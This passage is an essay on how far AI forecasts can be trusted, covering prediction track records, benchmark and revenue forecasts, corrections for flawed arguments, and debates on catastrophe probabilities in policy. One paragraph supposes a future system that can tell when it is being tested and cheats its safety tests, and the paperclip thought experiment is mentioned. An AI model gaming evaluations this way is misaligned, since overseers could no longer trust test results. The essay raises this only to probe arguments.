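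There was also reason at the time to doubt that speech recognition had a permanent error floor at the predicted level, because people make far fewer mistakes. Nobody had proved a limit, as mathematicians have for sorting. Moore's own earlier extrapolation, for a different task, had no floor. Errors in transcribing broadcast news fell in a straight line as training data grew exponentially, and in 2003 he calculated that they would reach zero after 600,000 to 10 million hours of recordings.

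A slowdown is therefore decent evidence about how fast existing methods will improve, but poor evidence of a limit unless there is a separate reason to expect one. However, two wrong judgements don't show that slowdowns usually end, and people are less likely to write about slowdowns that continue.

### Dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer to a survey. If forecasters gave probabilities, he used the year by which they gave AI a 50% chance of arriving. If they gave a date only for weaker or stronger AI, he used that date unchanged.

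The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 placed AI's arrival 16–25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts. They also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

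The conclusion about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how people justified their predictions, not whether they were experts. The "expert authority" category included experts who gave no reasons as well as non-experts who relied on experts. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both the supposed expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions.

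| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. The difference doesn't show which group is right. People who expect general AI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise.

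AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned set of 65 public predictions, with duplicates and survey results removed. In predictions made since 2000, the median date by which AI was considered more likely than not to exist was 2033 among researchers working on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers. Surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later. People with surprising views may be keener to publish them, so a collection of public predictions probably leans towards early dates.

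Only 15 of the original 95 predicted dates had passed by 2012, and all 15 predictions had failed. This was inevitable, because until somebody builds human-level AI, any prediction of when it will arrive is either wrong or still open. Researchers can therefore score only the predictions with the earliest dates. AI Impacts found that all six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. The median for the dataset was 30 years, so this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

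The old joke that AI is always 20 years away has a similar problem. If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, the median wait is always 20 years, and a consistent forecaster will name a later date every year until AI arrives. But the probability of going 60 years without AI would then be only one in eight. The long wait is therefore some evidence that the early forecasters were too optimistic, though much weaker evidence than a list of 15 failures suggests.

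Armstrong and Sotala's other reason for distrusting these dates, which does not depend on the spreadsheet, is that nobody gets quick feedback on predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Experts tend to perform well on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a later set of case studies, again found that experts were overconfident and that explicit models were better than expert judgement.

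More recent forecasts have shifted a lot. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, the answer was 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to two similar-sounding questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

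As of February 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. These figures come from *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032. Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass four fixed tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old video game. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for that question moved later, to August 2028, even while benchmark scores rose quickly.

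Forecasters should revise their dates in response to news, but revisions of several years within a year or two show how weakly evidence constrains the dates. Forecasts of general AI by a future date can't be scored yet. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can be checked soon, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives it about a 6% chance. It first proposes a more precise definition of powerful AI, because Anthropic's wording left room to argue about whether the forecast had come true.

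### Benchmark scores

Forecasts of AI benchmark results can be checked sooner than forecasts of when general AI will arrive. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

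| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results in the table aren't independent, because faster general progress raises every score, so they are closer to one large forecasting error than to four. If they were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of seeing all four, and the experts' about one in 500. If a single cause drove all four, the superforecasters' figure could be as high as 2.3%.

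The participants were too optimistic about clean energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. In 2026, the Institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its newer panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

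People who expected rapid AI progress have made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who took a survey around the end of 2024. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
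| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's forecast was almost exact for two benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. However, forecasting was easier for later respondents, who could take part of the year's progress into account because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That model alone raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to almost 72%.

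Flaws in the test may explain the one overestimate better than poor forecasting does. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down on SWE-bench Verified, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5–10%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't seen the answers would have had trouble reaching 88%. Other tests have similar flaws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found that 2% to 42% of questions on widely used benchmarks were invalid, depending on the benchmark.

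The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to score. In it, AI systems take over all coding at the start of 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors made the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline was close to the lead author's median forecast when they began writing. A detailed story will be wrong somewhere even if its authors' beliefs are reasonable, so they measured how fast real-world progress was compared with the scenario.

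The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. A simple average over the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, so the authors prefer to average over categories. By July 2026, their preferred estimate had also risen to nearer 75%. At a 65% pace, the 33 months from AI 2027's publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The authors get mid-2030 when they allow for slower growth in compute and staff.

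The overall figure combines very different results. SWE-bench scores rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. Another measure is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. This grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error. The authors also graded their own forecasts, and choices such as how to average changed the result by at least ten percentage points.

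Some forecasters who expected very fast AI progress moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), slightly earlier. So they had at first somewhat overestimated the pace of progress, while most experts in the tournament had underestimated it.

Fast progress can also make a forecast impossible to score. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the 2025 survey, published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She expected the longest coding task that a model completes in half of its attempts to grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this already looked clearly too low by early March. But METR, which makes the measurements, said in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities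 Index has held up better so far. She expected a top score of 169 by December, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September.

### Revenue and wider economic effects

The revenue forecasts were too low. The median respondent in the 2025 survey thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $16 billion in annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. Cotra, who was too optimistic about most of the benchmarks, predicted about $17 billion.

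Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, but many respondents expected it only to double or triple, so they would have forecast at most $19 billion even with the correct starting figure.

*AI 2027* came closer, forecasting revenue of $18 billion for its leading company, compared with about $20 billion for OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's essay suggested a figure nearer $100 billion, and according to the scorecard, companies were well behind that in spring 2026. Later reports may change that assessment. In August, Reuters reported from an unnamed source that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. If both figures are right, the two companies together had almost reached the $110 billion that Cotra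 expected for all three in December.

Other effects on the world were smaller than forecast. The survey's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project attributes much of this error to its starting estimate. It published the forecast before METR's trial, in which experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. The project later estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was roughly what it had previously believed it to be at the start of the year.

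None of these results tests a forecast of transformative AI. Companies can earn a great deal of revenue from AI before the economy as a whole grows noticeably faster. The tournament's questions about employment in rich countries and software's share of the American economy will not resolve until 2030.

### How much uncertainty the record justifies

For benchmarks a year ahead, the recent trend is a good central estimate. A range of 20 percentage points on either side of it would have just covered all four percentage scores in the 2025 survey. For forecasts several years ahead, the tournament results suggest assigning more probability to high scores than most experts did.

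Revenue forecasts need a much wider range, because the median forecast was off by almost a factor of two after one year. Cotra allows for this in her forecast for December 2026, giving a 60% chance that revenue will fall between $60 billion and $300 billion, a fivefold range. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her 90% range would be about 23-fold.

Dates for general AI combine uncertainty about the pace of progress with uncertainty about how far there is to go. In February 2026, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI within about three years and a 50% chance within about seven. If the wait is as likely to be longer than seven years by a given factor as shorter by that factor, the chance reaches 75% after about 16 years, so the middle half of the forecast runs from 2029 to 2042. The record does not support a much narrower range, since forecasters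 misjudged the pace by a third or more within a year and AI researchers' answers shifted by decades with the wording of the question. The failure of past predictions that general AI would arrive soon also doesn't justify ruling out early dates now.

Short-range accuracy has so far been little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophes. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year while one thinks such scores show that general AI is close and the other thinks they show very little. This is how Epoch AI describes the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued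 that general AI is decades away.

If one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 50%, the outcome is weak evidence about which of them has the better view of the world. If the event happens, someone who trusted both equally beforehand should give the first a 55% chance of being the better guide. A much larger disagreement can be more informative, as with the Mathematical Olympiad result, which the experts gave almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The lack of correlation in the tournament also doesn't rule out a link between skill at forecasting AI and good long-range judgement, because the 38 questions covered nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI.

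One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

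## How confident an argument about untested systems can make us

Track records are little help in choosing between long-range forecasts, so people have to judge the arguments behind them. Nobody can test those arguments directly, because the systems they concern don't exist yet. AI researchers can only study today's systems and reason about how later ones would differ.

A government that declines to make an estimate because the evidence is thin, and so leaves its policy unchanged, has still made a choice. Whether that choice was good depends on what the later systems are like.

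### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied safety reports that put the chance of a catastrophe very low, such as reports on whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. If a report gives a probability of one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Their formula adds the possibility that it isn't:

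P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

X is the event, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it is flawed. P(X|A), the figure in the report, is the probability of the event if the argument is sound. P(X|¬A) is a fallback, the probability a reader would give the event after learning that the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

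Doubt raises this estimate because almost any fallback is higher than one in a billion. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate close to 100%. Suppose an argument gives a 90% chance that transformative AI will arrive by a certain date. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is sound, and would otherwise put the probability at 10%. The overall probability is 34%:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34

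The table shows how the result changes with the reader's two judgements, if the argument itself still gives 90%.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 10% | Fallback of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 54% |
| 30% | 28% | 34% | 62% |
| 60% | 54% | 58% | 74% |
| 90% | 81% | 82% | 86% |

When the argument is doubtful, a reader's forecast depends heavily on the fallback, which is the probability they would assign if the argument were unsound. Two readers who both give the argument a 30% chance of being sound can end up at 28% and 62% because their fallbacks differ, and further debate about the argument won't resolve that difference. Transformative AI could still arrive by that date for reasons the argument left out. Critics sometimes overlook this and treat a flaw in the argument as proof that its conclusion is false, which amounts to a fallback of zero.

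Ord and colleagues thought that correcting for the chance of a flawed argument mattered mainly for very small probabilities, since it might only change a moderate one from 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is almost certainly sound, but arguments about future AI are much less secure, so the correction can be large whatever probability they give.

"Probing the Improbable" splits the chance that an argument is sound into the chance that its background theory is adequate, the chance that its model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculations are correct. Each kind of failure has happened. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low because physicists of his time did not know about radioactive decay. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out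 a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In 1999 a Mars spacecraft was lost because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

For a forecast based on effective compute, the theory might be that more effective compute keeps producing more general abilities. The model would include the assumed requirement, such as 1,000 times today's effective compute, and the rate at which efficiency grows. Someone who gives the theory a 70% chance of being sound, the model 45% and the arithmetic 95% should give the whole argument about a 30% chance. These numbers are invented, but the model is the most doubtful part because nobody has measured the requirement.

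Published science gives some idea of how common errors are. One analysis of biomedical papers put the retraction rate at 0.1–1%, after allowing for the weaker scrutiny that most journals receive. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Another analysis found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

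Even careful arguments in physics can contain errors. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole analysis has a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it reports. The collider had already run for five years when two researchers found a flaw that the experts had missed. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only have observed a planet that survived. Correcting this flaw lowered the risk estimate further.

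A second argument helps if it does not depend on the same assumptions as the first. Suppose two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being sound, and early transformative AI is 90% likely if at least one is sound and 10% likely if neither is. With only one of the arguments, the overall probability of early transformative AI is 34%. With both, there is a 51% chance that at least one is sound, which raises the overall probability to about 51% as well. Most arguments for early transformative AI share assumptions, particularly that current training methods will keep working at larger scales, so a second one usually adds less than this.

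### Where the burden of proof lies

Many people's first reaction to forecasts of transformative AI is that such a wild claim needs exceptionally good evidence. Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he first reacted this way too, and he tries to quantify the reaction. He suggests that when a claim seems too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. If a founder says that her startup will be the next Google, the simple view is that almost none of the huge number of startups become anything like Google. That gives her claim a low starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome it.

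The burden of proof depends on the exact claim. Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in human history. If there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, one picked at random has between a one in 100,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He argues for the upper end, because a civilisation that might last billions of years is still near its beginning, when the most important events are more likely. Raising the probability from one in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence that is about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Raising it to 30% takes evidence that is about 430 times as likely.

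Transformative AI by 2100 is a less extraordinary claim. Karnofsky gives it about a two-thirds chance. He cites a model that gives 20%, based only on how long and how hard people have tried to build general AI. Going from 20% to two thirds takes evidence that multiplies the odds by only eight. He says forecasts for 2036 or sooner need stronger evidence, because steady economic growth over the past 200 years makes him especially sceptical of them.

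He also warns against general rules such as disbelieving anyone who says their own cause is hugely important. Some people presumably will live in the most important century, and any of them who followed such a rule would fail to recognize it. The best reply is that the rule would still be right in almost every other century, and that someone who abandons it will believe a lot of false alarms. We can accommodate both points by using the rule to set a starting probability and then letting evidence change it, as long as a realistic amount of evidence could overcome it.

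### Thought experiments and measured trends

A trend is the most obvious evidence to add, but trends can miss abilities that appear only once systems reach a certain size. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt introduced his series *More is different for AI* by contrasting an "engineering" approach, which extends what researchers observe in current systems, with a "philosophy" approach, which reasons about what very capable systems would do. He started mostly on the engineering side and came to think researchers need both.

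Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, recommends comparing future AI with several "anchors", or things it might resemble. Two of these are current AI and human beings. A third is an ideal optimiser, a system that finds the best possible way to reach its goal. Nick Bostrom's well-known example is an AI told to make paperclips that turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. No present-day system behaves like that, but the example shows that an instruction can leave out almost everything its author cares about. Benchmark trends would not reveal this, because the scores measure how well a system does a task and give little evidence of what it would do with far more power.

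Another of his thought experiments concerns learning during use. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. If future systems did most of their learning this way, training might have less control over their behaviour, and the change could come quickly because this kind of learning is much faster than training.

Steinhardt also argues that thought experiments are often right about the broad issue but wrong about the details. Early ones involved a single AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. Treating AI as an ideal optimiser also ignores most of what researchers know about neural networks, including that they often generalise to new cases in natural ways. He thinks people who rely on this picture tend to be too pessimistic.

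A reader of Steinhardt's post *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* objected that all his evidence of sudden changes came from experiments, and asked whether the philosophical approach had ever made better predictions. Steinhardt replied that the two approaches have different strengths. He thought most AI researchers relied 95% on observation and 5% on philosophy, and he preferred something closer to an even split. In *Anchor weights for ML*, he gives current AI a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems a weight of 3, and thought experiments a weight of 2. He considers it indefensible to give either current AI or thought experiments five times the weight of the other.

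The reader's objection is strong. Nobody has kept a record of how often thought experiments about AI come true, and people remember the successful ones. A thought experiment can show that something is possible, but we need further evidence to say how likely it is. A commenter on the second post also pointed out that the weights are hard to apply in general, because future systems may resemble people in one respect and current AI in another.

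Thought experiments are still useful for finding flaws in arguments based on trends. If someone argues that a future system will be safe because each earlier one passed its tests, we can ask what would happen if the new system could tell when it was being tested. Asking this reveals an assumption in the argument, though it doesn't show that the system will cheat. Until someone has checked that assumption, the reader should be less confident that the argument is sound.

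### Are probabilities of catastrophe fit for policy?

Estimates are hardest to defend when the event is human extinction, since there is no past case to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on such numbers. A government that restricts what people do has to justify the restriction to them, they argue, and a number without a method behind it cannot do that. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence. They do not object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event.

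A forecaster could try to supply that evidence from past cases, as a car insurer does with data on similar drivers. People have tried using animal extinctions, deadly accidents and the industrial revolution as similar cases for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A well-tested theory could also supply the evidence. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

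We therefore have to rely on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of superforecasters' estimates ran from almost zero to 1%. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

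Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whose estimate to trust. They imagine one forecaster who gives the true probability of every event and another who does the same but never gives a forecast below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the first would get the better score under a common scoring rule. That number is large partly because they assume that the forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and if every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be. Even that is far more than the tournament's 172 questions, and skill at predicting rare bank failures might not carry over to AI.

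They expect the errors to lean towards high estimates, partly because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons why estimates might be too low, but leave these aside because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions.

The strongest reply, from a reader's comment on the essay, is that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why governments shouldn't also want policies that would help if the risk is high.

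Another defence is that numbers make disagreements visible. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at Metaculus in response to the essay, argues that probabilities are useful for policy even when the event is unique. According to a summary posted with it, probabilities complement tools such as scenario planning and let people track who forecasts AI progress well. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports this defence. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret numbers in wildly different ways, but the number also let people see how much risk her "optimism" included.

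A different reader pointed out that the chance of a catastrophe depends on what people do about it, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to divert it, so a risk estimate that includes their efforts could be low even though the efforts were essential. With AI, it is unclear what "no efforts" would mean, because companies already work on making their products controllable. To judge whether a particular policy would help, a forecaster therefore needs two estimates of the probability of catastrophe, one with the policy and one without it.

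The critique makes a good case against basing policy on any single figure when well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100. It doesn't show that the risk is low or that restrictions are wrong. The formula of Ord and colleagues is open to the same criticism since, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say, no model can be used to calculate its own chance of being wrong. The formula's inputs are guesses, but including them is better than leaving them out, which amounts to assuming that the argument is certainly sound.

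### Long chains of steps and one-sided arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere distrusts very high estimates for other reasons. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at around 10% and thinks something has gone wrong when people say 80% or more. One of his doubts is about arguments with many steps.

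If a conclusion requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all six hold is 26%. With ten steps it is 11%. Every added requirement makes a story less likely, even though the extra detail can make it more convincing. For example, a software intelligence explosion within months needs returns to research to be high enough, AI researchers to make up for a shortage of chips, and huge numbers of them to work in parallel. If each of these has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the explosion has a 22% chance, and someone who considers only one of the conditions will be far too confident.

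Listing steps can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is, for example when the list covers only one of several routes to it. If three independent routes to the same result each have a 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%. Transformative AI might come from larger training runs, better algorithms or a design nobody has thought of, so the failure of one route would not rule it out.

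The forecaster may also forget that the steps are related. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of the six steps has a 95% chance if it is easy and a 65% chance if it is hard. Each step then has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all six is 41% instead of 26%, because success at one step is evidence that the others will succeed too. Too much caution about each step also makes the final estimate too low. Someone who writes 80% for six steps that each deserve 95% gets 26% when the right answer is 74%.

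Sempere describes a dispute of this kind between Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares of MIRI. Carlsmith split the risk from AI into a series of steps, which tends to give lower estimates, and Soares argued that this method is biased. People who expect a catastrophe often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong. Sempere felt social pressure to accept Soares's argument outright, but he would rather give some weight to each possibility. He leans towards thinking that a catastrophe requires several things to happen. For instance, AI might cause a great disaster without causing extinction, so extinction requires a further step.

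A step belongs in the multiplication only if the conclusion can't happen without it. Making the opposite list is a useful check. A forecaster might list six things that must go wrong for a catastrophe and get 26%, then list six things that must go right to avoid one and also get 26%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one list must have left out other routes to its outcome or treated related steps as independent. Safeguards also change the calculation, because if any one of four safeguards would prevent the disaster, all four have to fail for it to happen.

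Carefully multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps doesn't help if the concepts in those steps are vague. Sempere points out that many early arguments about AI risk imagined systems very different from today's neural networks, and he isn't sure which of the concerns still apply. He accepts that an AI of unlimited ability would be dangerous, but doubts that this reveals much about particular systems in the near future, where the same danger might first appear in a milder form. The best reply is that old arguments can still apply to new systems if they depend only on something those systems share with the imagined ones, such as training that rewards results, though someone has to check this case by case.

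His other main doubt is that people may hear better arguments for one side only because more effort went into finding them. A small, intelligent community has spent years working out why AI might be catastrophic, and no community has spent the same effort on the opposite case. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. If ten people look for arguments on one side and one person looks on the other, the first side will probably have more arguments and better answers to objections, whichever side is right.

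In a discussion that Sempere quotes, a fellow forecaster compares this imbalance of effort to religious apologetics, where defenders greatly outnumber full-time critics. But the forecaster notes that defenders of evolution also compiled many replies to creationists, and they were right. An imbalance of effort is therefore a reason to give less weight to how one-sided the debate looks, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false, and it doesn't rebut any particular argument.

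### Believing and acting

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions, while the philosopher Huw Price places it on people who want to dismiss the risk. Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's boosters. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at about one in 100.

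Price's argument is about how sure people should be before they act, which is separate from what they should believe. He does not claim to know whether AI will be catastrophic. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. A doctor, for example, can keep a patient in for tests while believing the patient is probably fine.

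Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a $1 billion testing programme would halve its probability. If that probability is p, the programme saves 0.5 × p × $1 trillion on average, so it is worth funding if p is above 0.2%. A long halt to AI development that also halves the probability but costs $200 billion is worth it only if p is above 40%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 34% should therefore both support the testing and oppose the halt, despite their disagreement about the risk.

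A policy's effect is also uncertain. If the testing programme has only an even chance of working at all, the threshold doubles to 0.4%. A measure that made things worse would not be worth taking at any probability, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions increase the risk is very important and needs its own evidence.

Price suggests a very crude upper limit of one in ten million on the risk people should tolerate from AI that threatens the whole species, roughly the chance of a serious accident on an airline flight. At that probability, the $1 billion programme would be worth its cost only if we valued the loss at $20,000 trillion or more. Some people would say that human extinction is worse than that. But Price's limit leaves out the cost of precautions, so it works better as a threshold for investigating a risk than for banning something.

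If tiny probabilities of enormous losses always count, someone could block any activity by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those same numbers unsupported. Ord and colleagues give a better answer, using the example of dropping a pencil. Dropping it could conceivably destroy the world, but so could not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out because neither has a plausible mechanism. People have proposed mechanisms both for an AI catastrophe and for harm from restrictions, so the two risks don't automatically cancel and we need to estimate both.

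The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they describe ways to limit the damage from being wrong, such as layering safeguards so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster. Such measures fit the expected-cost reasoning because they can be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities. The dilemma is harder for measures that are expensive or difficult to reverse.

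### What can support a claim about a future system

The kinds of evidence below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest. The order can change, for instance if a trend is short or an argument's main steps have passed good tests. An expert's estimate given without reasons has no fixed place on the list, because readers can't tell what it is based on.

1. A measured trend on the same task, extended over a short period. Forecasters can use it to predict next year's benchmark score and can take the margin of error from past mistakes.
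2. A relation found in small systems that has already predicted larger ones. The scaling curve of Chen and colleagues passed such a test, which is good support for another eightfold increase in compute but much weaker support for their projection to a run about 8,000 times larger.
3. A trend in one quantity used to predict another. Researchers can measure effective compute fairly well, but the amount needed for transformative AI remains a guess.
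4. The frequency of loosely similar events, such as past technologies that transformed the economy. This gives a starting probability, which can change a lot with the choice of events.
5. A thought experiment or causal argument with clearly stated assumptions that nobody has tested together. It can show that an outcome is possible and suggest what to measure.
6. An analogy with a single case, such as human evolution. In *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives evolution an eighth of the weight of current AI and human beings even less. Such an analogy can suggest an idea worth testing, but gives little reason to believe it.

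## Combining trends, base rates and arguments in one forecast

Forecasters who want a single probability have to combine evidence of very uneven strength. They can start from a base rate, extend a measured trend until it reaches an assumed requirement, or average forecasts from several models or people.

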